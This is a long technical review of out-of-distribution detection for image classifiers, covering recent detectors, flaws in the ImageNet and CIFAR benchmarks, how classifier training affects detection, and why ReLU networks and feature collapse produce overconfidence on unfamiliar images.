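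Altering the training images can help as much as changing the detector. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 76.0% to 77.5% and that of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%. The 82.2% was the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues think varied images make a network rely less on incidental details that also occur in OOD images, though they did not test this explanation. Other alterations had mixed effects. PixMix, for example, lowered ASH's far-OOD score from 95.7% to 92.2%.

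Outlier exposure gave the largest improvements on CIFAR but lowered classification accuracy by about half a point. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet-1K, so the table uses the smaller ImageNet-200.

| Training data | Near-OOD: MSP | Near-OOD: outlier exposure | Far-OOD: MSP | Far-OOD: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
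| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

On CIFAR-100, training with outliers helped more on images that resembled those outliers. The outliers looked much like the near-OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, and AUROC rose by 8 points on near-OOD images but by less than 4 on far-OOD ones. The benefit can extend to other kinds of image, since CIFAR-10's far-OOD score also rose by about five points. However, LogitNorm, a training method that keeps the logits at a fixed overall length, reached 96.7% on the same CIFAR-10 far-OOD test without any outliers.

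### Newer detectors on the same networks

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 are designed to make feature distances more reliable. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis detector often fails because the norm (length) of the feature vector varies too much within and between classes, which violates the method's assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. In one transformer they studied, images with small feature norms got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Images of a single colour often have small feature norms, so the detector could accept a black square as familiar.

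Their remedy is to scale each feature list to length one before fitting the averages and the covariance matrix. Across 44 ImageNet networks, this lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The detector for the transformer had wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images in ten of 17 sets of simple artificial images, and after the change it did so in none.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask how much a new image would increase the diversity of each class. Let h be the image's features scaled to length one, u_c the main direction of class c's features, and λ_c the average of (u_c · h)² over that class's training images. After some simplification, the novelty of the image for class c is approximately

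2 − 2(u_c · h)² / λ_c

An image scores 0 if it lines up with the main direction as well as the average training image does, and 2 if it is at a right angle to that direction. The detector adds up these scores over the most probable classes, giving more weight to classes with higher softmax probabilities. In some cases it also subtracts a similar score for the whole training set.

Pasarkar and Dieng compared their detector with earlier ones on ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Their ResNet-50 scores for MSP and ASH match those of Zhang and colleagues, so the two sets of results are comparable. The near-OOD and far-OOD figures below are AUROCs averaged over the individual test sets.

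| Detector | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | ViT-B/16 near | Swin-T near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 46.5 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 96.5 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| AdaSCALE | 84.4 | 97.3 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 77.6 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Vendi novelty | 79.1 | 96.1 | 79.6 | 83.3 |

On the ResNet-50, AUROC has risen since MSP by 8.4 points for near-OOD images and 12.0 points for far-OOD images. The two gains differ more as a share of MSP's ranking errors. The chance of ranking an OOD image above an ID one fell by about a third for near-OOD images, from 24.0% to 15.6%, and by about four fifths for far-OOD images, from 14.8% to 2.7%. Even AdaSCALE accepts 52% of near-OOD images when it accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 66% for MSP.

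The gains from editing features did not carry over to the transformers. ASH scored close to chance on ViT-B/16 and below chance on Swin-T. SCALE's designers argued that their method works because ID images have larger average features than OOD images, but Pasarkar and Dieng point out that this need not be true of transformers. The detector with the highest near-OOD score is different for each of the three networks. Pasarkar and Dieng chose the detectors' settings using images of random noise, so better tuning might raise some of these scores.

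When detectors have similar scores, speed may be a reason to choose one over another. On the ResNet-50, classifying and scoring one image took 0.8 milliseconds with Vendi novelty, 2.5 with AdaSCALE and 65 with the relative Mahalanobis detector. The Vendi detector worked just as well with only 1% of the training images.

Regmi's own near-OOD figures for AdaSCALE include a third test set, ImageNet-O, so they are not comparable with these. ImageNet-O's images were chosen because a ResNet-50 classifies them with high confidence. That addition alone lowers MSP's near-OOD average from 76.0% to 60.2%.

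Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that a network's loss curves more sharply around OOD images than around ID ones. Measuring this for every parameter would take too long, so their detector, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. With pₖ as the softmax probability of class k and wₖ as the weights that turn features into its logit, the score works out as

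FOLD(x) = Σₖ pₖ ‖wₖ − w̄‖²

where w̄ is the average of the weights, each counted in proportion to pₖ. The score is near zero when one class has almost all the probability. It is high when the probability is split between classes with very different weights. FOLD also partly evens out the length of the feature list before computing the probabilities.

FOLD scores below the best detectors on ImageNet-1K. With a ResNet-50, its best version averages an AUROC of 88.3% over all five OOD test sets, compared with 88.7% for ASH and 92.1% for AdaSCALE. However, FOLD is steadier across datasets. Combined with ReAct, it averages 87.9% over the two CIFAR and two ImageNet benchmarks, while ReAct alone averages 86.3% and ASH 83.8%.

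*RankOOD*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, changes the training instead. When an ordinary classifier recognises an airplane, it tends to rank the other classes in a typical order of probability. RankOOD trains the network to reproduce that order for each class, and treats departures from it as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. On ImageNet-200 it reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 85.3% without training on outliers, compared with 84.8% for outlier exposure and 83.3% for MSP. Its far-OOD score of 92.1% is below ASH's 93.9%. The comparison somewhat favours RankOOD because it trains for 300 to 500 passes through the data, while Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 100.

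### How much comes from the network and its data

The network and its training data can matter as much as the detector. Many networks now train on the larger ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K. Müller and Hein tested several network designs with and without this step. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better) on NINCO, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

| Network | MSP, ImageNet-1K only | MSP, with ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis++, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis++, with ImageNet-21K |
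|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.1% | 46.2% | 50.5% | 28.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 62.9% | 41.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 63.8% | 38.7% | 43.0% | 18.4% |
| DeiT3-B | 66.7% | 61.0% | 57.2% | 38.8% |

For ConvNeXtV2-L, the extra data alone lowered FPR95 by 25 points and the better detector alone by 21. Together they lowered it by 45 points, to 18.4%, the best result on NINCO that Müller and Hein report. AdaSCALE reaches 45.8% on NINCO, but with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Most of the difference between the two results may therefore come from the network and its training data. With ImageNet-1K alone, the much newer ConvNeXtV2-L and Mahalanobis++ reach 43.0%, only slightly better than AdaSCALE on the old ResNet-50.

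Web-scale training has helped less consistently. Zhang and colleagues compared three transformers of the same size: CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained only on ImageNet-1K. CLIP did much better than the ImageNet network on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD images. DINOv2, with a classification layer trained on ImageNet, did better on both. The tests used only simple detectors for CLIP, such as MSP, so they may understate how well it can perform.

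Training on more images does not guarantee a better detector, either. Müller and Hein also tested a ViT-B/16 trained first on two billion captioned images, the way CLIP is, and then on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet. With Mahalanobis++, its FPR95 averaged 28.1% over the five OOD test sets, compared with 28.3% for a ViT-B/16 trained first on ImageNet-21K. The plain Mahalanobis detector did better on the ImageNet-21K model, averaging 25.7%.

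Extra training data also makes it less clear what the test measures. SSB-hard, the other near-OOD test set, takes its classes from ImageNet-21K. A network trained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned to classify images from those classes, even though the benchmark counts them as unknown.

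## Do the benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detection benchmark is supposed to measure how well a detector separates images of trained classes from images of new ones. Many standard benchmarks measure this only roughly, because a large share of their OOD images actually show trained classes. Detectors can also respond to differences in style or image processing, and their ranking changes with how the underlying classifier was trained.

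### Trained classes in the OOD test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) checked the OOD test sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K. They looked at 400 random images from each set and counted those that showed an object from any of the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. They ignored images they couldn't decide on, at most 6.7% of any sample.

| OOD test set | Images that show a trained class |
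|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the figure for SSB-hard has a margin of error of about five points either way.

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that a whole class in the OOD set overlaps with a trained class. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. The rest is incidental, meaning that the OOD label is correct but the image also contains an object from a trained class. Photographs of table knives often show a plate, and many of the "striped" images in Textures show zebras.

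Contamination can give a stronger classifier a worse score. One test image shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1K class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with a probability above the detection threshold, so the test counted this as a wrong acceptance. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with a probability below the threshold, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

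Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated images from their samples and retesting the same transformer. On Species, this lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector, so the full test set had made both detectors look worse than they were and understated the difference between them. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained an object from a training class.

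### A test set checked by hand

Filtering by label does not solve the problem, because the labels have unrecorded overlaps. WordNet, the source of ImageNet's class names, arranges them in a tree from general to specific. "Police dog" is neither above nor below "German shepherd" in this tree, but most of the pictures in the "police dog" class show German shepherds. Filtering with a neural network would require a detector that can already do the task the test set is meant to test.

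Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore checked every image themselves to make NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from Species, and rejected any class that could fit any name of a trained class. For instance, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class lists "orangutan" as well as the Latin name of the Bornean species. They then viewed each image beside a transformer's five most probable classes, which helped them remember all 1,000 trained classes. They removed the image if it showed an object from a trained class or if they were unsure. This left 5,879 images.

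Scores on NINCO differ greatly between classes. The best of the tested detectors accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. Telling them from sea lions is difficult but possible, since a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the seals "fur seal". NINCO's average score depends on which 64 classes the researchers chose, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a camera might photograph.

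### How much can contamination limit a score?

SSB-hard remains in the near-OOD group that Zhang and colleagues chose for ImageNet, and recent work such as *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses it.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) created the original version in *Open-Set Recognition*. For each candidate class in ImageNet-21K, they added up the number of steps through the WordNet tree to every ImageNet-1K class. They put classes with small totals in the hard set and those with large totals in the easy set. One near match barely changes a total over 1,000 classes, which may be why even SSB-easy is badly contaminated.

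Suppose a detector scores the contaminated 41.6% of SSB-hard exactly like ordinary ID images and separates the other 58.4% perfectly. Its AUROC is 50% on the contaminated images and 100% on the rest, so overall it is

0.416 × 50% + 0.584 × 100% = 79.2%

Its FPR95 would be 0.416 × 95%, or 39.5%. These figures are illustrative, not a measured limit. They rest on a strict definition, under which one orange in the background makes a photograph in-distribution, and on the assumption that detectors treat such a photograph like any other in-distribution image.

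Some detectors do better than this. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, reached an AUROC of 92.7% and an FPR95 of 33.1% on SSB-hard with the ViM detector. Even if the detector separated the uncontaminated images perfectly, it must have rated the contaminated ones as less familiar than ordinary ID images in at least 82% of comparisons, since (92.7 − 58.4)/41.6 is 0.82. Those ratings are mistakes by the strict definition, but they raise the AUROC.

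The object from a training class may be too small in many of these pictures to affect the detector. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K, so the "new" class in the foreground may not have been new to it. Either possibility makes a high score on SSB-hard difficult to interpret.

### Unfamiliar images inside ImageNet

The in-distribution side of the test has errors too. The ReImageNet project relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two trained annotators examine each of these using reverse image search, a multimodal model's description and a list of similar classes. A third annotator joined for disputed images. The annotators agreed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did show one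 of the 1,000 classes, and 980 remained undecided.

Ordinary benchmarks count it as a false alarm when a detector flags one of the 655 images. This hardly affects published scores, because the images make up only 1.3% of the validation set. However, they are very difficult as a separate OOD test set. EVA02-L with its best detector accepted 65.0% of them at the usual threshold, compared with 16.9% of NINCO. They are harder than typical unfamiliar images because the people who built ImageNet had already mistaken every one of them for a trained class. One advantage over NINCO is that a detector can't pick them out by their source.

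### New classes or new styles?

NINCO's images come from websites and datasets with their own cameras, framing and subjects, so a detector might flag them for their style instead of their class. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce this problem, using only images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K.

ImageNet-OOD excludes the ImageNet-1K classes and every broader or narrower class in WordNet. It also excludes all organisms, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the tree. Without organisms, it can't show how well a detector handles an unfamiliar animal. The dataset leaves out classes that could count as unusual examples of a broader trained category, too. Choosing classes that look clearly different from the trained ones then took 20 hours, and ruled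 out violas because they look like violins. Checking individual images took another six hours. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The table gives average AUROCs for 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the detector should accept the drawings of trained classes in ImageNet-Sketch and reject the photographs in ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
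|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors hardly improve on MSP when images show new classes in a familiar style. ASH, for example, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the low scores may come from poor settings, because the researchers used the settings that each detector's inventors recommended and did not tune them for the 13 networks.

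The researchers also concluded that newer detectors are more sensitive than MSP to changes of style. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with a probability of almost 100%, and every detector rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still gave "ostrich" a probability of 98%, and MSP rated the picture as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy rated it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

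Two experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution detectors respond to how an image looks, not only to whether its class is new. The first compared artistic renditions of trained classes with ImageNet-OOD photographs of new classes. Both sets were equally far from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a separate network, but the detectors Energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renditions more reliably. The second ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random parameters. These networks had not been trained on any images, so every AUROC should have been near 50%. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to rate blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Their scores must therefore partly reflect simple image properties unrelated to training.

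The maximum logit achieves a slightly higher AUROC than MSP for finding new classes, though the two rank ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. The gain comes from ImageNet photographs that the classifier mislabels, which the maximum logit rates as more familiar than MSP does. But an engineer who wants to catch the classifier's errors needs those photographs to get low familiarity scores.

### Measuring the shift by degrees

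In their 2024 paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues object to any sharp line between ID and OOD. They compare the problem to the ancient puzzle of how many grains a heap of sand can lose before it stops being a heap. Some benchmarks count "African bush elephant" as OOD even though "African elephant" is a trained class. The researchers' own benchmark, IS-OOD, instead sorts ImageNet-21K images by how much they differ from ImageNet-1K.

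To separate content from style, they rotate CLIP's list of image features so that one half describes what the picture shows and the other half describes how it looks. They learn the rotation from short texts. Changing "dog" to "cat" in "a sketch of a dog" should mainly affect the content half, and changing "sketch" to "photo" should mainly affect the style half. The semantic shift of an image x is then

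D_sem(x) = the smallest distance between the content half of x and that of any ImageNet-1K image

The covariate shift uses the style half in the same way. With eight levels of each, the images fall into 64 groups.

On a ResNet-50, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. MSP's AUROC rose by an average of 5.6 points with each semantic level and fell by about 2 with each covariate level. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift affects detection most, which seems to conflict with ImageNet-OOD.

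The results conflict less than they seem to. ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, whereas Yang and colleagues tested drawings and sculptures. When Long and colleagues generated images in stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors flagged more of them as the style became more extreme. Levels of content and levels of style also have no common unit, so comparing the two slopes can't establish which kind of shift matters more. Some images at the lowest semantic levels probably show classes from the training set, in which case part of the 40-point rise comes from having fewer such images at higher levels.

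### Resizing, tuning and a leaked class

Differences between datasets can also come from the software that prepares them, as with the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD v1.5 rejected. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced these images, and *CSI* (2020) traced their artefacts to faulty image operations and supplied corrected versions.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the LSUN images with several standard resizing methods and found that detection scores varied widely by method, although the scenes were the same. Even ordinary resizing can leave a strong signal. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank photographs, enlarged them again and kept only the difference from the original. A ConvNeXt V2 trained on these differences identified the collection a photograph came from 88.5% of the time,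 compared with 84.2% when trained on the photographs themselves. Resized LSUN images are still used, for example in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026).

Tuning a detector on its own test outliers is a more direct fault. OpenOOD v1.5 uses different images for validation and testing, but they sometimes come from the same dataset. OpenImage-O supplies both the validation outliers and one of the far-OOD test sets for ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet supplies both validation outliers and a test set for CIFAR. Training outliers raise the same concern. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* attributes much of outlier exposure's success on small benchmarks to the training outliers being close to the test outliers in feature space. The method did much less well on large benchmarks, where it is hard to collect outliers that cover the possible shifts.

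*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a mistake that reversed a result. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing. Memos were labelled OOD in the test, but both the classifier's training data and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. The detector rated memos as familiar, which counted as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

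The same paper proposes a check for such leaks. A supposed OOD class may have been part of training if a simple classifier with access to the labels can separate it almost perfectly, but the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65. The check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. Balachandran applied it to 24 standard combinations of classifier and OOD dataset, and it flagged only a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a difficult pair with no leak. He did not check the ImageNet benchmarks, but a leak seems unlikely when the OOD images come from a separate dataset with different classes.

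### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

Vaze and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition came from better classifiers. On small benchmarks, the correlation between a classifier's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.95. They then trained the MSP baseline for longer, with more varied images and softened labels. This raised its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%, above the best earlier method's 79.3%. When they gave the leading specialised method the same training improvements, its average score was almost identical to the maximum logit's.

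On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for SSB-hard and 0.63 for SSB-easy across many network designs. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, using eight OOD test sets. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate classifiers tended to have higher AUROCs, with a rank correlation of 0.38. This rise came mainly from networks trained to resist deliberate attacks, which have low ordinary accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, which suggests no clear relationship rather than worse detection.

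Part of the link between accuracy and detection is arithmetic. If a classifier labels a share a of the ID images correctly, then

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID images against OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(mislabelled ID images against OOD)

Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC averaged 90.7% for images the classifier labelled correctly and 67.7% for those it mislabelled. If those two figures stayed the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy would add 0.23 points of AUROC, even if the network's outputs for OOD images did not change. GRAM, a detector that compares statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% on both groups, so higher accuracy would not raise its AUROC in this way.

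Some ways of raising accuracy also damage the signals that detectors use. MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images into one, made features sparser and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so that ID and OOD images overlapped more. This can explain why Vaze and colleagues saw such a strong trend within the ResNets. A larger network can improve both accuracy and detection, while a new training method may raise accuracy but worsen detection.

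The detectors also responded differently to the training methods. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, while the type of OOD image explained 34%. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely. ReAct, ASH and SCALE were at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop detectors. GRAM ranked second and lost only 1.7 points on average when the training changed.

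*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), reached a similar conclusion with smaller image datasets, three training methods and two main network designs. They compared OOD images only with ID images that the classifier had labelled correctly, which removes the arithmetic advantage of more accurate classifiers. On a convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were among the best detectors for near-OOD images, while detectors based on the geometry of the features were more competitive for far-OOD images. On a vision transformer, the best detectors were often those that measure how poorly an image's features can be reconstructed from a few main directions.

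They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier from eight measurements of its training features and classification weights, without any OOD images. The measurements describe how tightly each class clusters and how the classes are arranged. After fitting the method on one convolutional design, they used it to shortlist detectors for another. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available one than any fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so an engineer with such a network still has to test several detectors on it.

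### What "OOD" means for web-pretrained models

For a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, a new class is neither a possible answer nor a label used in training. A model trained on extra data, however, may have seen labeled examples of a class that it can't give as an answer. Vaze and colleagues noticed that a vision transformer detected new classes better than expected from its accuracy, but it had trained on the supposedly unseen classes before its final training on ImageNet-1K.

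Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether ImageNet-21K training helped most on the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K, and found no substantial difference between those classes and the rest. The extra data seem to improve the features more generally, so exposure to the exact classes may not be the main advantage.

It is hard to establish that any common object is new to a model that learns from web images and captions. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models on the 655 unfamiliar images from ImageNet. They used NegLabel, which compares each image with the trained classes and a list of other words, and changed only the list.

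| Words added to the trained classes | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other detectors) | 77.8% |
| Words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each trained class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the 522 kinds of object | 13.8% |

The last row shows that the models could already distinguish most of these objects from the trained classes, but needed a list that included the correct names. The method in that row can't be used as a detector, because nobody knows those names in advance.

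For web-pretrained models, "OOD" still has a clear meaning if it refers to anything outside the user's list of classes. A wildlife survey can use that definition to set aside pictures of unlisted species. But these models may score well on a benchmark by recognising familiar objects that are missing from the list, so a high score is weak evidence of how they will respond to something they have never seen. Li, Lu and colleagues make a broader objection, arguing that the detection task is misposed even for ordinary classifiers.

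## Why are standard classifiers confident about unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image for two reasons. Very far from the training data, the structure of a standard network pushes almost every prediction towards certainty. Closer to the data, where a photograph of a new kind of animal would lie, the main cause is training, which teaches the network to tell its own classes apart but does little to teach it how those classes differ from everything else.

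### Certainty at a distance

Most convolutional networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction.

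The proof treats an image as a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a growing factor α. Each ReLU in the network is either on (its input is positive) or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits are linear in the input. The possible on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't return to it. The line through αx therefore crosses a limited number of borders and then stays in one region forever. In that last region, the logit of class k is

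f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + b_k

where v_k and b_k are fixed. As α grows, the b_k terms stop mattering, and the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same v_k, which is almost always true of a trained network, and it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest logit.

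Suppose the logits along such a line are (2a, a, 0.5a). At a = 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, so the top class gets 63% of the probability. At a = 10, the logits are 20, 10 and 5, and the top class gets 99.995%. If the logits are divided by a temperature of 1,000, as in ODIN, the top class still reaches 99.995%, but at a = 10,000. The maximum logit is no better as a detector. It rises from 2 at a = 1 to 20 at a = 10, which makes the more distant input look more familiar.

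Some other classifiers don't have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with the distance to a training example x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be infinitely far away. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. Each of four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

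Strange but valid images can therefore trigger the effect. The theorem does not predict how confident a classifier will be about a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, because the photograph's brightness and contrast are similar to those of the training photographs.

Hein and colleagues separated the two cases in a second experiment. They trained one CIFAR-10 network to give every class equal probability on smoothed noise images. They trained another with the same goal, but replaced each noise image with the nearby version they found that made the network most confident. The table shows the average probability of the top class, which can't be lower than 10%.

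| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The strongest training nearly eliminated the network's confidence on noise and greatly reduced it on images of house numbers. It had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose images look like CIFAR-10's but show other classes. Even the network trained this way became 99.9% confident when the researchers scaled up the noise far enough, as the theorem predicts.

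### What training leaves out

Training rewards a classifier for separating its classes, so it can rely on any features that do this. Li and colleagues, who consider the detection task misposed, trained a small network on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many clear pictures of dogs as trucks. The range of probabilities it gave the dogs was nearly identical to the range it gave real trucks, so no rule based on those probabilities could tell the two apart. The network had learned to distinguish trucks from cars, which didn't require recognising fur or legs, and the features it used happened to group the dogs with the trucks.

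The features can fail in the same way. Suppose the inputs are points on a plane, with dogs clustered around (−2, 0) and cats around (2, 0). A network can separate them by keeping only the first coordinate, but it then maps the point (2, 50) to 2, the centre of the cats. A detector that measures distances between features will rate this point as a typical cat, although it is far from every cat in the original plane.

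Researchers call this feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced it with two clusters of points similar to these. Their network squashed the whole plane onto a line and moved a point from an unrelated area on top of one of the classes. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) cites feature collapse as a reason distances and densities in feature space can fail to show that an input is new.

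Collapse should be worst when all the training images have something in common. If every image is a chest X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray would help a detector reject a holiday photograph, but it doesn't help a classifier tell sick patients from healthy ones. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that under idealised training

I(x_d; z) = 0

where x_d is the information about the shared domain, z is the list of features, and I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. The proof assumes that training keeps only what the labels require. Real networks may discard less, and the paper extends its analysis to partial collapse.

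*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the same process geometrically. When the images within each class look alike, the learned features vary in only about as many directions as there are classes. A two-class X-ray network could have thousands of features that together vary in about two directions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are less vulnerable because the classes come from varied settings, and the networks need some information about those settings to separate them. Good scores on these benchmarks may therefore not carry over to medical or satellite images.

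The loss of information is probably not complete in practice. The multi-layer detector in Gutbrod and colleagues' medical tests relied heavily on differences between scanners, so at least part of the network had retained some information about an image's source.

### Forcing a network to preserve distances

One remedy is to require that different inputs have different features. A bi-Lipschitz network f satisfies

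L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with L₁ greater than zero. The left side prevents collapse, because two inputs that are far apart must have features that are far apart. The right side stops small changes to the input from causing huge changes in the features.

Networks with residual connections can limit how much the distances between inputs shrink or grow. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so that f(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, and c is below 1, then f keeps every distance between 1 − c and 1 + c times its original size. With c = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 units apart have features between 5 and 15 units apart. Engineers enforce the limit on g by rescaling its weights during training.

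Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this constraint on classifiers whose last step is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD inputs. The constraint raised one model's AUROC from 49.8%, no better than guessing, to 95.9%, and another's from 87.6% to 95.8%.

These results probably overstate how much the constraint would help an ordinary classifier. The unconstrained models used an older network design than the constrained ones, so the design may account for some of the gain. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also show that the training objective of these models directly encourages collapse.

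The guarantee doesn't hold for most practical networks either. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that image networks need downsampling to perform well, and downsampling discards information. Most researchers had also found that a looser limit on g worked better, even though it removes the guarantee. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections. Training a network to reconstruct its input from its features did not prevent collapse.

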